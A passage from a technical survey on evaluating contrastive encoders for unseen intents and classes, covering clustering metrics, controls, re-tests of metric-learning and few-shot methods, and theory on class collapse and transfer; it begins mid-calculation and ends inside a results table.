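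ARI = (14 − 6) / (½(18 + 22) − 6) = 8/14 = 0.57

A perfect grouping scores 1, and a random one scores 0 on average. The lowest possible score is −0.5, according to *Mining Electronic Health Records to Investigate Effectiveness of Ensemble Deep Clustering* (2026).

Normalised mutual information, or NMI, measures how much the cluster reveals about the class. It uses entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is the uncertainty about a label in bits. The class labels have an entropy of 1.585 bits and the cluster labels 1.459. Knowing the cluster settles the class except in cluster 1, which holds half the sentences and leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information is therefore 1.585 − 0.918/2 = 1.126 bits, and

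NMI = 1.126 / (½(1.585 + 1.459)) = 0.74

*Unsupervised Multimodal Intent Discovery via MLLM-Guided Concept Generation and Semantic Propagation* (2026) divides by the average of the two entropies, which is called arithmetic normalisation. Dividing by the larger entropy would give 0.71, and dividing by the smaller would give 0.77, so two papers can report different NMI values for the same clusters.

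### The number of clusters

Most experiments give k-means the true number of classes, but the bank would not know how many new intents its logs contain. The table below shows how other numbers of clusters would change the scores for the same 12 sentences. Purity is the share of sentences that belong to the most common class in their cluster.

| Clusters | Purity | Accuracy | ARI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
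| 2: A with B, and C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 3: A with half of B, the rest of B, and C | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 4: A, two halves of B, and C | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 12: every sentence alone | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

With four clusters, no cluster mixes classes, yet accuracy stays at 0.83 because half of B has no class left to match. Putting every sentence in its own cluster is useless but gets perfect purity and an NMI of 0.61. *TraceCompiler* (2026) reports a real case in which 50 clusters of dialogues, compared with nine reference labels, had a purity of 0.930, an NMI of 0.668 and an ARI of only 0.235. The clusters were mostly finer than the labels, which may be harmless to a person reading them but cause problems for a system that needs one cluster per intent.

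NMI also rises with the number of classes, even when the encoder has learned nothing. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) clustered photographs using image networks with random weights. One network had an NMI of 23.6 out of 100 on a dataset with 200 classes and 81.2 on one with about 20,000. NMI on the 150 intents of CLINC150 therefore can't be compared with NMI on the 20 tags of StackOverflow. Adjusted mutual information avoids this problem by subtracting the value expected by chance.

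Giving both the fine-tuned and the frozen encoder the true number of clusters keeps the comparison fair, but both scores are then higher than the bank could expect. Singhal and colleagues assume the total number of intents is known, and they use it even when choosing which phrases link messages together. Some clustering algorithms don't need this number. In *CIM-Embed*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used HDBSCAN, which estimates the number from the data and can leave outliers unassigned. They trained an encoder with SupCon to group products by attributes such as colour, from images and text, and tested it on 50 product categories excluded from training. It scored 95.0 on V-measure, which equals NMI with arithmetic normalisation, against 53.1 for the best general-purpose encoder. The product categories were new, but colours and materials can recur across categories, so the gap is weaker evidence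 about new classes than it looks.

### Known and new classes need separate scores

When messages about known and new intents are mixed together, one overall score can hide low accuracy on the new ones. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) reports a contrastive method that got 0.90 accuracy on the known intents of BANKING77 and 0.34 on the new ones, though its NMI over both was 0.87. If a quarter of the messages had new intents, its overall accuracy would be 0.76. An encoder with 0.70 accuracy on both would score lower overall, despite being twice as accurate on the new intents. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies is a better summary, because it is low whenever either is low.

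Separate scores can still mislead if the matching is free to reassign outputs tied to known classes. *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a classifier with one output tied to a known class and another free for a new class. The classifier assigns seven photographs of the known class and 46 of the new class to the known output. It assigns five of the new class and 44 of the known class to the free output. It has therefore got 12 photographs right and 90 wrong, but optimal matching swaps the meanings of the two outputs and counts the 90 as correct.

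Wang and colleagues re-scored seven image classifiers, keeping each known class assigned to its own output and matching only the remaining outputs to new classes. On Herbarium 19, a plant dataset with 683 classes, one classifier's accuracy on new classes fell from 38.3 to 12.6 per cent, and it dropped from second place to last. On CIFAR-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes, no score changed. Intent datasets with many similar classes are probably more like Herbarium 19. The classifiers had trained on unlabelled photographs of the new classes, so these classes were not strictly unseen.

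Matching known and new classes separately doesn't solve the problem, because one output can then count as correct for both a known class and a new one. *PACO* (2026) reports scores for separate matching and for a single matching over all classes, and treats the latter as the main score because it is stricter. With k-means, none of the clusters has a fixed meaning, so Wang and colleagues first use the labelled examples to identify the clusters of known classes.

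The problem does not arise if the read-out covers only test classes. But such a test leaves out the error the bank fears most, mistaking a found card for a lost one.

### Scoring a rejection

For rejection, a read-out gives each message a novelty score, such as its distance from the nearest known example. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random new message gets a higher novelty score than a random known one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95 per cent, is the share of new messages accepted as known when the cut-off accepts 95 per cent of known ones. If the cut-off accepts 19 of 20 known messages and three of ten found-card messages, FPR95 is 0.30. Lower is better, and random scores give 0.95.

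A model can have a fairly good AUROC but a poor FPR95. Uppaal and colleagues tested whether RoBERTa could reject news items from unseen categories. With a nearest-neighbour read-out, the frozen encoder had an AUROC of 0.816 but an FPR95 of 0.845, so it would have accepted most of the new items as known. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy on the known categories raised the AUROC to 0.925 and lowered the FPR95 to 0.465.

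They also tried the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a text lies from the average of each class after rescaling every direction by how much the embeddings vary along it. This lowered the AUROC to 0.550 for the frozen encoder and to 0.877 for the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning therefore raised the AUROC by 0.33 with the Mahalanobis distance and by 0.11 with the previous read-out, for the same encoders and texts. A fair comparison uses the read-out that works best for the frozen encoder.

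### Controls

An improvement over the original encoder shows that fine-tuning helped, but not that the contrastive loss was responsible or that a method using fewer resources would have done worse. Six controls address the main alternative explanations.

Comparison with a strong frozen sentence encoder shows whether fine-tuning only repaired a poor starting point. BERT is a weak baseline because it was not pre-trained to compare whole sentences. When Mesgar and colleagues replaced it with SimCSE, which was trained contrastively on general text, the frozen encoder reached 91.2 per cent on the same new intents. Fine-tuning SimCSE on the training intents raised this to 91.9 per cent, a gain of less than one point, compared with 22 points for BERT. Fine-tuned BERT still scored about 26 points below frozen SimCSE, which had never been trained on intents. With only one labelled example per intent,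 fine-tuning SimCSE helped somewhat more, raising accuracy from 80.0 to 82.7 per cent at best.

Whitening tests whether the gain comes only from spreading the embeddings out. It subtracts the average embedding μ and rescales the result using the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the embeddings vary:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

After whitening, the embeddings vary equally in every direction. For example, the four points (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) all end up at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. Whitening takes seconds and needs no labels, so a contrastive loss ought to beat it. But whitening does not always help. The Mahalanobis distance, which includes a similar rescaling, made frozen RoBERTa much worse at rejecting unseen news categories. A tester should therefore try the frozen encoder with and without whitening, and pick whichever does better on the validation classes.

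To separate the effect of the contrastive loss from the effect of the labels, a study can compare against a model trained on the same labels with cross-entropy. Labels can help a great deal without a contrastive loss. Zhang and colleagues found that cross-entropy training on roughly 1,000 labelled examples from CLINC150 or HWU64 was enough for IntentBERT to do well on intents as remote as questions about Covid-19. Uppaal and colleagues included this control for rejection, comparing cross-entropy alone with a mixture of cross-entropy and SupCon. In their results for unseen news categories, the two methods match to three decimals in all eight columns of the table. Separate training runs are unlikely to match so exactly, so one row may be a copying error, and the comparison is weak evidence that the losses are equally good.

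Continuing the original pre-training on messages from the training classes, without their labels, tests whether the encoder merely got used to the domain's vocabulary and style. Uppaal and colleagues adapted RoBERTa this way but then fine-tuned it with cross-entropy, so their result does not isolate the effect of the unlabelled text. This text must also exclude messages from the test classes, or the encoder will have seen them without labels and those classes will no longer be fully unseen.

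Each loss should get the same number of tuning trials, with the same encoder, embedding size and training data. If the number of trials differs, a method may win because its inventors tried more settings for it than for its rivals.

Finally, the model should be chosen using validation classes that are absent from both training and testing. If a tester trains for 20 rounds and reports the round with the best test score, part of that score is luck. Validating on new messages from the training classes avoids this, but it favours the round that is best for known classes, which may come after performance on new ones has started to fall. Fabozzi, Kim and Goetzmann (2026) took a similar precaution in *Beyond Sentiment Classification*, where they trained a model to rate emotions in text. For each test, they left one emotion out of both the training set and the validation set used to choose the model.

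Using the test labels to choose clustering settings can have little effect on the score. Xu and colleagues first chose their HDBSCAN settings this way. When they chose them on separate product categories instead, the score rose slightly, to 95.2. The settings hardly mattered because their encoder separated the groups so clearly, but a tester cannot count on that in harder cases.

### A re-test on images

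Metric learning, the field that trains encoders to place similar items close together, has long tested image encoders on unseen classes. In 2020 Musgrave and colleagues found that many of the field's reported gains came from unfair comparisons. Papers often reported more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss from 2006, which pulls positives within one distance and pushes negatives beyond another. One widely cited paper used a newer network than its rivals did. Before any metric learning, the newer network scored 48.7 per cent on a dataset of birds, against 41.1 for the older one. Most papers had no validation set and reported the best score on the test classes. Many also copied low baseline figures that seem to come from a 2016 paper, whose version of the old losses used only a small fraction of the pairs in each batch.

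Musgrave and colleagues then tested 13 losses, one of them also with a method for selecting informative pairs, on equal terms. Every loss used the same pre-trained network, embedding size and batch size. They gave each loss 50 rounds of automatic tuning on the first half of the classes, using four-fold cross-validation in which the validation classes were always absent from training. They then trained ten times with the best settings and tested on the other half of the classes. The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour had the same class:

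| | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained network | 50.5 | 43.3 | 47.3 |
| Contrastive loss of 2006 | 59.7 | 69.8 | 69.3 |
| InfoNCE | 58.1 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| Cross-entropy, normalised | 58.8 | 72.6 | 71.7 |
| Best loss on each dataset | 60.2 | 74.7 | 71.7 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped with unseen classes, by 9 to 27 points for the contrastive loss. The choice of loss mattered far less. The best loss beat the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006, by less than one point on birds, about two on products and five on cars. In each case the best was a classification loss, not one that compares pairs. Musgrave and colleagues call the progress "marginal at best", which is a little harsh for cars, where the difference is well outside the margin of error.

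They also used a stricter score, MAP@R. For an image whose class contains R other images, MAP@R is the sum of the precision at each correct image among the R nearest neighbours, divided by R. If there are ten images to find and only the nearest neighbour is correct, nearest-neighbour accuracy is 100 per cent but MAP@R is 10. For cars, the contrastive loss had a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 69.8 and a MAP@R of 17.2. Most images of unseen car models were therefore closest to an image of the same model, but the models did not form clean clusters. The same could happen with new intents, and few-shot classification would then work much better than grouping.

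Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*, independently compared losses on the same three datasets with a different network. They also found that the methods had levelled off at similar scores, with "much higher saturation than indicated by literature". Musgrave and colleagues point out that this study did not address tuning on the test classes, so it confirms the similarity of the losses but not the effect of avoiding such tuning. *Do Different Deep Metric Learning Losses Lead to Similar Learned Features?* (2022) also concludes that the losses perform similarly, but it uses the models Musgrave and colleagues trained, so it adds little independent support.

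Newer comparisons are less consistent. *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss* (Zeng, 2025) reports that triplet loss, which requires a positive to be closer than a negative by a fixed margin, consistently beats contrastive loss on four image datasets, including birds and cars. *Variance & Greediness* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven losses, and contrastive loss was ahead on birds, at 51.4 per cent against 46.4, while the worst loss scored 21.9. These gaps are much larger than those Musgrave and colleagues found, but the sizes of the training and test sets suggest that the same classes occur in both. If so, the results concern new examples of known classes and do not contradict the earlier finding.

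### A re-test on few-shot text

Dopierre and colleagues compared few-shot methods for text by giving them all the same BERT encoder, which they first adapted to each dataset by continuing its pre-training. Each method had previously used whatever encoder was current at the time, so nobody could tell whether newer methods were better or only had better encoders.

The methods differ in how they compare a query with the support set. A matching network averages the query's similarity to each example of a class. A prototypical network compares the query with the average of each class, and its loss is a softmax over those distances, so it is closely related to InfoNCE. Relation networks learn the comparison itself, and induction networks also learn how to summarise a class. As a baseline, Dopierre and colleagues put an ordinary linear classifier on BERT. They fine-tuned BERT and the classifier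 on the training classes, then froze BERT and fitted only the classifier on the support examples of the test classes.

Sharing an encoder changed the order. On a set of Amazon reviews, where each task is to separate positive from negative ones, the published scores had been 68.2 per cent for prototypical networks and 85.6 for induction networks. With BERT in both, they were 80.0 and 79.3. On intents and question types the newer methods fell far behind, as five-way episodes with five examples per class showed:

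| | CLINC150 | Home robot, 54 intents | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 98.4 | 91.8 | 79.2 |
| Matching network | 97.7 | 89.1 | 69.6 |
| Linear classifier | 97.2 | 79.8 | 75.7 |
| Relation network, better version | 77.9 | 69.0 | 51.8 |
| Induction network | 43.8 | 40.6 | 33.9 |

On CLINC150, the plain classifier came within about a point of the best method. That test is too easy to tell the top three methods apart, and the home-robot data separates them better. The induction network did badly even on the training classes, so its low scores are due to failing to learn the task and are little evidence about transfer.

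Small details of the set-up changed scores as much as the choice of method did. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine similarity lowered the prototypical network's score on the home-robot data from 91.8 to 85.6, a drop larger than the gap between that network and the matching network. Part of the drop may come from temperature. Dopierre and colleagues multiplied all cosines by five, equivalent to a fixed temperature of 0.2, and another value might have suited the method better. On the Amazon reviews, earlier work had always used the same five support examples per class. Drawing new ones for each run changed most scores by one to three points, about the same as the gap between many of the methods.

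Later work by Mesgar and colleagues supports the main findings, but simple baselines were strong only with a suitable encoder. A prototypical network with BERT averaged 91.4 per cent on four intent datasets with five examples per class, slightly ahead of every other BERT-based method in the comparison. Nearest neighbour almost matched the prototypical network on frozen SimCSE but fell far behind it on frozen BERT. The check is not fully independent, because Mesgar and colleagues took the splits and episodes from another paper by Dopierre and colleagues and also credit the prototypical network to it.

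## Should clusters learned on known classes carry over to new ones?

In most of the re-tests above, training on known classes helped with new ones. In theory, it should help if the new classes are of the same kind as the old ones, but it could also hurt because it collapses each class to a single point.

### A guarantee for classes from the same pool

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, gave the standard argument for why a low contrastive loss should lead to accurate classification. They assume a pool of latent classes (categories that exist whether or not anyone has labelled them), each with its own distribution of texts. A positive pair is two texts drawn independently from one randomly chosen class. A negative is a text from a second randomly chosen class, which may be the same as the first. The test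 classes come from the same pool and have the same distributions of texts.

The guarantee is about a mean classifier, a close relative of the prototype method. It scores a text by the dot product of its embedding with each class's average embedding. With one negative per anchor, the training loss is the average of

ℓ(f(x) · f(x⁺) − f(x) · f(x⁻)), where ℓ(v) = log₂(1 + exp(−v))

This is InfoNCE with two candidates, a temperature of 1 and logarithms to base two. An encoder that gives every text the same embedding has a loss of exactly 1. Call the contrastive loss U, and let M be the mean classifier's loss, averaged over pairs of different classes. If r is the probability that two random draws pick the same class, then

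M ≤ (U − r) / (1 − r)

plus an error term that shrinks as the number of training pairs grows.

The proof uses the convexity of ℓ. The contrastive loss in effect classifies x by comparing it with one random example of each class, and replacing those examples with class averages cannot raise the average loss. In a fraction r of cases, both draws pick the same class, so the two averages are equal and the loss is at least 1. Therefore U ≥ (1 − r)M + r, which rearranges to the bound.

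With three equally common intents, r is 1/3, and a contrastive loss of 0.5 guarantees that M is at most 0.25. With 77 intents, the same loss guarantees only that M is at most 0.49, because far less of the loss comes from unavoidable collisions between draws. If labels ensure that every negative comes from another class, r is zero and the bound is M ≤ U. Arora and colleagues also prove a version for unlabelled data, with a penalty for spread within classes. Tight clusters are therefore an advantage for classes in the pool.

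The theory was tested on text by treating 3,029 Wikipedia articles as classes, with 200 sentences from each. A small network was trained contrastively on sentences from the same article. Using class averages, it could identify which of two random articles a sentence came from 97.7 per cent of the time, and a network trained by ordinary classification did equally well. With ten articles to choose from, the contrastive network scored 87.4 per cent and the classification network 87.2. With only five labelled sentences per article, the contrastive network still reached 96.9 per cent for two articles and 83.5 for ten. But every article in the test had also supplied sentences for training, so the experiment did not involve unseen classes.

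Without labels, it is an idealisation to assume that the two examples in a positive pair are drawn independently from the same class. SimCSE, for instance, pairs a sentence with itself, not with a separate message about the same topic, such as lost cards. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) argues that the assumption is plausible if the latent classes are very fine, such as a specific type of car. SupCon fits the assumption better because it can pair two separately drawn messages that share a label.

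The shared pool is a bigger obstacle. If the bank trains on three intents, the pool contains those three, so the guarantee does not cover messages about found cards. It would take another theorem to show that training on many intents from one source makes a further intent from that source easier to classify.

### New classes outside the pool

*Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (Alvandi and Rezaei, 2025) extends the bound in two ways. The first covers known classes whose texts have changed, as when the bank buys a rival with different customers. Suppose no class average moves by more than ε and no embedding is longer than R. The difference between two classes' scores then changes by at most 2Rε. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in its input, it rises by at most 2LRε. For embeddings of length one and L = 1, a shift of 0.1 raises the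 loss by at most 0.2.

The theorem has a sign problem because it subtracts the shift term, which would make a larger shift appear to improve the guarantee. The paper's discussion treats the term as a penalty, and the argument supports that reading. The proof also shifts only the class averages and still draws the texts to be classified from the old distribution, so a real change of customers could hurt performance more than the theorem implies.

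A proposition in the appendix, stated without proof, covers new classes. It uses the convex hull of the known class averages, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For the bank's three intents, the hull is a filled triangle. If the average found-card embedding lies at distance d from the nearest point of the triangle, the penalty grows by up to 2LRd under the proposition. The guarantee is therefore stronger the closer a new class's average is to the hull.

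This distance is a poor guide to whether new classes can be told apart. Messages about found cards and messages about cards delayed in the post might both average to the middle of the triangle. Both would have a distance of zero, and no mean classifier could separate them. But a class far outside the triangle might be easy to recognise because nothing else is near it. The proposition gives a worst case, and the actual result may be much better.

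Alvandi and Rezaei's experiments concern known classes in altered images, so they do not test the proposition about new classes. In one, the same seven kinds of object appear as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A contrastively trained encoder with a mean classifier told two kinds apart 79.0 per cent of the time in photographs, where the class averages had moved least, and 65.9 per cent in sketches, where they had moved most. This fits the penalty for shift, although sketches may be harder for other reasons.

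### Details that training can discard

Suppose the bank labels messages only as "card" or "loan", and later needs to separate lost cards from stolen ones. Before training, the encoder might place lost-card messages 45 degrees to one side of a common "card" direction and stolen-card messages 45 degrees to the other, with loans in the opposite direction. A lost-card message has a cosine of 0 with a stolen-card message and −0.71 with a loan message. With the stolen-card message as the only positive, the loan message as the only negative and a temperature of 0.5, the contrastive loss is 0.218. If the encoder moves both kinds of card message onto the common "card" direction, the cosines become 1 and −1 and the loss falls to 0.018.

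Both arrangements separate cards from loans perfectly. The second has a much lower loss, but no read-out could distinguish lost cards from stolen ones with it. Arora and colleagues give an extreme example of the same tendency, in which one encoder separates two classes perfectly but spreads each class widely, and another maps every text to zero. Minimising the contrastive loss selects the encoder that maps everything to zero, which is useless for classification, because the loss penalises spread within a class even when a classifier could ignore it.

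The argument has limits, because a briefly fine-tuned language model may stop well short of such a merger. It also concerns only coarse-to-fine transfer, which means testing on subclasses of the training classes. The lost and stolen messages were all labelled "card" in the training data, so the loss directly rewarded merging them. But found-card messages that arrive after launch were never grouped with others under a label, so training affects them only through the encoder's shared weights.

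*The Details Matter* (2022), an image paper from Stanford, uses a thought experiment about training on a random sample of the data to explore this difference. If two subclasses of one class are both common, both will be in the sample and SupCon will merge them. If one is missing, its distance from the other depends on how different the two are and on what the encoder can represent. In photographs with deliberately unequal subclasses, large subclasses formed tight clusters, while images from small ones were scattered across the space, which avoided the collapse but made them no easier to group.

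### Class separation and transfer in image models

The best direct evidence on whether tightly clustered classes hurt transfer comes from images. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, eight times with each of nine classification objectives, none of them contrastive. They then froze each network and fitted a logistic regression to its embeddings on eight other image datasets.

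They measured class separation as

R² = 1 − (average cosine distance within classes) / (average cosine distance overall)

Class separation is 1 when every class has collapsed to a point and near 0 when examples of a class are as far apart as any other examples. Ordinary cross-entropy had the lowest separation, 0.35, and the lowest ImageNet accuracy, 77.0 per cent, but it transferred best to most of the datasets. A squared-error loss had a separation of 0.85 and slightly higher ImageNet accuracy, 77.2 per cent, but its accuracy at recognising car models was 15.3 per cent, against 60.3 for cross-entropy. Across the objectives, the rank correlation between separation and average transfer was −0.93.

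Different losses vary in many ways, so a second experiment is more informative. Kornblith and colleagues took one loss, a cross-entropy whose class scores are cosine similarities, and varied only its temperature:

| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Car models | Types of food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9 | 0.24 | 62.9 | 73.4 |
| 0.04 | 77.6 | 0.56 | 45.1 | 66.0 |
| 0.08 | 77.6 | 0.77 | 25.7 | 53.7 |

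Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 lowered accuracy on car models by 19 points but did not change accuracy on the known classes, so testing only the known classes would have missed the drop. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that higher temperatures make collapse harder to prevent in SupCon.

The exceptions support the same explanation, that greater separation helps with the classes the model was trained on and hurts with others. On a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are also ImageNet classes, slightly greater separation helped a little. It also helped when Kornblith and colleagues discarded the ImageNet classifier and refitted it on 40,000 images. They describe embeddings with greater separation as "overfit" to the training classes rather than to the training images.

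The choice of loss made little difference once they fine-tuned the whole network on each new dataset, with average accuracy between 85.1 and 86.4 per cent for all nine objectives. The problem therefore concerns frozen encoders with simple read-outs, the setup used in most tests on unseen intents.

These results may not carry over to language models, for two reasons. The networks were trained only on ImageNet labels, whereas BERT is trained first on general text and then only briefly on intent labels. The transfer datasets are also often very different from ImageNet's classes. Kornblith and colleagues note that one study of few-shot image classification found that greater class separation raised accuracy, while another found that lower separation did.

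### How much spread a class should have

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, study coarse-to-fine transfer with SupCon itself. They prove that if SupCon collapses each training class to a single point, the error on subclasses approaches its maximum as the data grow. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because their measure counts a prediction as correct only if the right subclass gets clearly more probability than the wrong one. An even split between two subclasses therefore counts as a complete failure, although guessing between them would be right half the time.

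Their remedy adds a second loss that pushes examples of the same class apart. For an anchor i and an altered copy i′ of it, the added term is

−log [ exp(zᵢ · zᵢ′ / τ) / Σₚ exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) ]

where p runs over other examples with the anchor's label. A weight between 0 and 1 divides the total between this spread term and a version of SupCon. In their tests on photographs, classes stayed collapsed at low weights, kept some spread in a narrow middle range, and dissolved at high weights.

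For subclasses to be recognisable, each has to be compact and the whole class has to be spread out. Chen and colleagues show that the error on a subclass depends on the ratio of its own spread to that of the whole class. If an encoder can place any example anywhere, two card messages can swap positions without changing the loss, so the bank could have a well-spread "card" class in which lost and stolen cards are thoroughly mixed. Altered copies help keep subclasses compact, because similar images have similar copies. Removing the copies lowered accuracy by 35.4 points. As another way to preserve detail, Chen and colleagues appended the embedding of an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, to the contrastive one.

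They trained image encoders on coarse labels, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier on fine labels. Every contrastive model also had a cross-entropy head for the coarse classes. The table gives fine-label accuracy on three of their five datasets:

| | 2 coarse, 10 fine | 20 coarse, 100 fine | 67 coarse, 200 fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 51.8 | 56.1 | 43.9 |
| InfoNCE | 77.6 | 60.5 | 44.9 |
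| SupCon and InfoNCE | 77.6 | 55.7 | 46.1 |
| SupCon and spread term | 77.1 | 58.7 | 45.8 |
| SupCon, spread term and autoencoder | 79.1 | 65.0 | 49.6 |

SupCon did the most damage with two coarse classes, animals and vehicles. Chen and colleagues attribute this to collapse being easier with fewer classes. Even there, the collapse was far from complete. SupCon reached 51.8 per cent accuracy on the ten fine classes, whereas a classifier that could only distinguish animals from vehicles would reach at most 20 per cent.

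The spread term improved on SupCon in all five datasets. Adding ordinary InfoNCE, the more familiar self-supervised remedy, was less reliable. It recovered 26 points with two coarse classes but did not help with 20. The autoencoder gave a further gain on every dataset, but it also made the embedding longer, so some of that gain may come from the extra dimensions.

Lee and colleagues object to the spread term on theoretical grounds. Minimising it alone can place examples of the same class further apart than examples of different classes. They recommend the plain self-supervised loss instead, which treats examples from all classes as negatives. Their theorem on how much of this loss prevents collapse covers any number of classes, while Chen and colleagues' analysis of spread covers only two or three.

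In Lee and colleagues' own experiment with 100 ImageNet classes, moderate spread transferred best, but the gain was small. Average accuracy on 11 other image datasets was 68.0 per cent with SupCon alone and 69.1 with an even mixture of SupCon and self-supervision, which prevents collapse. It was 63.1 with self-supervision alone, which uses no labels. The best balance varied by dataset. A mixture with 80 per cent self-supervision beat SupCon by almost five points on types of food, while SupCon alone did best on a dataset of 101 object categories.

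The projection head may explain why near-collapse reduced transfer performance so little. Lee and colleagues measured variance in the head's output but discarded the head before testing transfer, so the reduction could be larger in methods without a head.

These image results suggest that the number and specificity of the training classes matter as much as the loss. With two coarse classes, SupCon discarded much of the information needed to distinguish the fine classes. With 100 specific classes, it learned better features than self-supervision did, even for other datasets. An encoder trained on 50 or more intents is closer to the second case than an encoder trained on "card" and "loan" is.

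### Coarse labels and fine intents in text

An, Tian and colleagues (2022) ran the closest text equivalent in *Fine-grained Category Discovery under Coarse-grained supervision with Hierarchical Weighted Self-contrastive Learning*. They trained BERT on broad labels, then used k-means with the true number of clusters to look for fine categories. The broad labels were the ten domains of CLINC150, 18 groups of HWU64 intents, and the 7 fields of a collection of scientific papers with 33 subfields. The training data included texts from every fine class under their broad labels, so no class was unseen.

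The table gives the adjusted Rand index, multiplied by 100:

| | CLINC150 | Scientific papers | HWU64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without labels | 16.4 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| BERT with broad labels | 32.3 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| SimCSE | 23.6 | 13.0 | 8.4 |
| SimCSE with broad labels | 37.0 | 34.5 | 31.8 |
| An and colleagues' method | 64.8 | 51.6 | 48.2 |

Training on broad labels roughly doubled the score for fine categories, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about collapse. Some of the gain comes from clusters no longer mixing domains, but this cannot explain all of it. On CLINC150, putting every message in the right domain and then splitting each domain at random into 15 clusters would score only about 6. BERT trained on broad labels scored 32, so its representations still separated many intents within a domain.

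The result doesn't refute the argument, because BERT learned the broad labels through cross-entropy, which does not directly reward merging messages as SupCon does. BERT was also a weak starting point, as its nearest-neighbour results showed earlier. An and colleagues did not test an encoder that already groups intents well, where training could damage more of the existing grouping.

A self-supervised loss gave mixed results here too. Adding SimCSE to training on broad labels raised clustering accuracy from 45.9 to 52.5 per cent on CLINC150 and from 39.4 to 41.3 on scientific papers, but lowered it from 42.4 to 34.0 on HWU64. A loss that spreads messages apart won't necessarily separate them by intent.

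An and colleagues' own method did much better with a different kind of positive. It applies the broad labels at the eighth of BERT's 12 layers and again at the last. A contrastive loss then pulls each message's final embedding towards its own layer-eight embedding. Other messages are negatives, weighted 1.4 if they have a different broad label and 1.0 if they have the same one, so the loss pushes messages from different domains apart more strongly than messages within a domain.

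On CLINC150, clustering accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the full method and 53.2 per cent without the layer-eight positives. Removing any other component lowered accuracy by less than three points. Accuracy on the ten domains stayed at about 98.7 per cent, so the extra spread inside domains did not make the domains harder to tell apart. An and colleagues suggest that the layer-eight embedding lies near the centre of its domain and acts as an anchor. It may also retain details of the message that later layers would otherwise lose, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

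### Reading an earlier layer or stopping early

If training on known classes mainly changes the last layers, a developer could take embeddings from an earlier layer. Kornblith and colleagues compared the inner layers of networks trained with different losses and found clear differences only in the last third. Discarding a projection head after training relies on the same idea. An and colleagues' result is weaker evidence for this approach, because they used layer eight during training but still clustered the final embeddings.

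In *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024) fine-tuned six pre-trained image models on 15 classes and tested every layer on five held-out classes. In one dataset, the held-out classes were flowers, such as tulips and poppies, chosen because ImageNet has no classes for flower species. In the other, they were Chinese calligraphers, whom the models had to recognise by their handwriting.

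The layer that best separated unseen classes varied by model. It was in the first third of one model, at the end of another, and somewhere between in several others. Each model's best layer was usually the same in both datasets, so it seems to depend more on the model's design than on the classes. A developer could therefore look for it with validation classes. Dyballa and colleagues picked the best layer using the unseen classes, which slightly inflates their scores.

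Even at the best layer, unseen flowers did not form good clusters. K-means reached an NMI of 0.04 to 0.26 on them, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 on the known classes, though some of that gap comes from having five classes instead of 15. A linear classifier trained on 500 labelled flower pictures was right 67 to 90 per cent of the time, so the embeddings still held much of the information needed to tell the flowers apart, but not in a form k-means could use.

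The evidence for stopping early is weaker. Dyballa and colleagues trained for 500 rounds, and in most models the separation of unseen classes fell at least once while accuracy on known classes generally kept rising. This is a reason to check unseen classes during training, but it does not show that an early round is generally best. Kornblith and colleagues found that class separation under cross-entropy peaks early and then declines, so stopping early could end training when the encoder is most specialised. With their other losses, separation levelled off or kept growing, so stopping early would make more sense. A fixed rule such as "train for three rounds" would therefore suit only some losses.

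## Does it help to classify new classes from a few examples?

Training an encoder on known intents usually makes new intents easier to classify from a few examples. Most of the benefit comes from the labels, and a contrastive loss adds a few points at most. The best evidence is a 2022 study in which Zhang and colleagues added a contrastive loss to IntentBERT. They took the test intents from other datasets and ran most of the controls needed to isolate the effect of the contrastive loss.

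They trained BERT on the 90 intents in six of CLINC150's ten domains. They left out banking and credit cards because these resemble BANKING77, and used the other two domains to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They then froze the encoder and tested it with a logistic regression on 500 random episodes from each test dataset. Each episode had five intents, with two or ten labelled examples and five queries per intent.

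The test datasets were BANKING77, HWU64 and HINT3, a collection of 2,011 messages under 51 intents about mattresses, fitness supplements and online gaming. The table gives percentage accuracy with two examples per intent:

| | BANKING77 | HINT3 | HWU64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT | 57.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| Frozen BERT, whitened | 73.0 | 65.7 | 76.0 |
| Cross-entropy training | 80.4 | 77.1 | 90.6 |
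| Cross-entropy, then whitening | 82.5 | 78.5 | 87.2 |
| Cross-entropy with contrastive regulariser | 83.5 | 79.3 | 91.5 |
| Cross-entropy with correlation regulariser | 83.9 | 80.2 | 90.8 |
| Cross-entropy with both regularisers | 85.2 | 81.2 | 90.7 |

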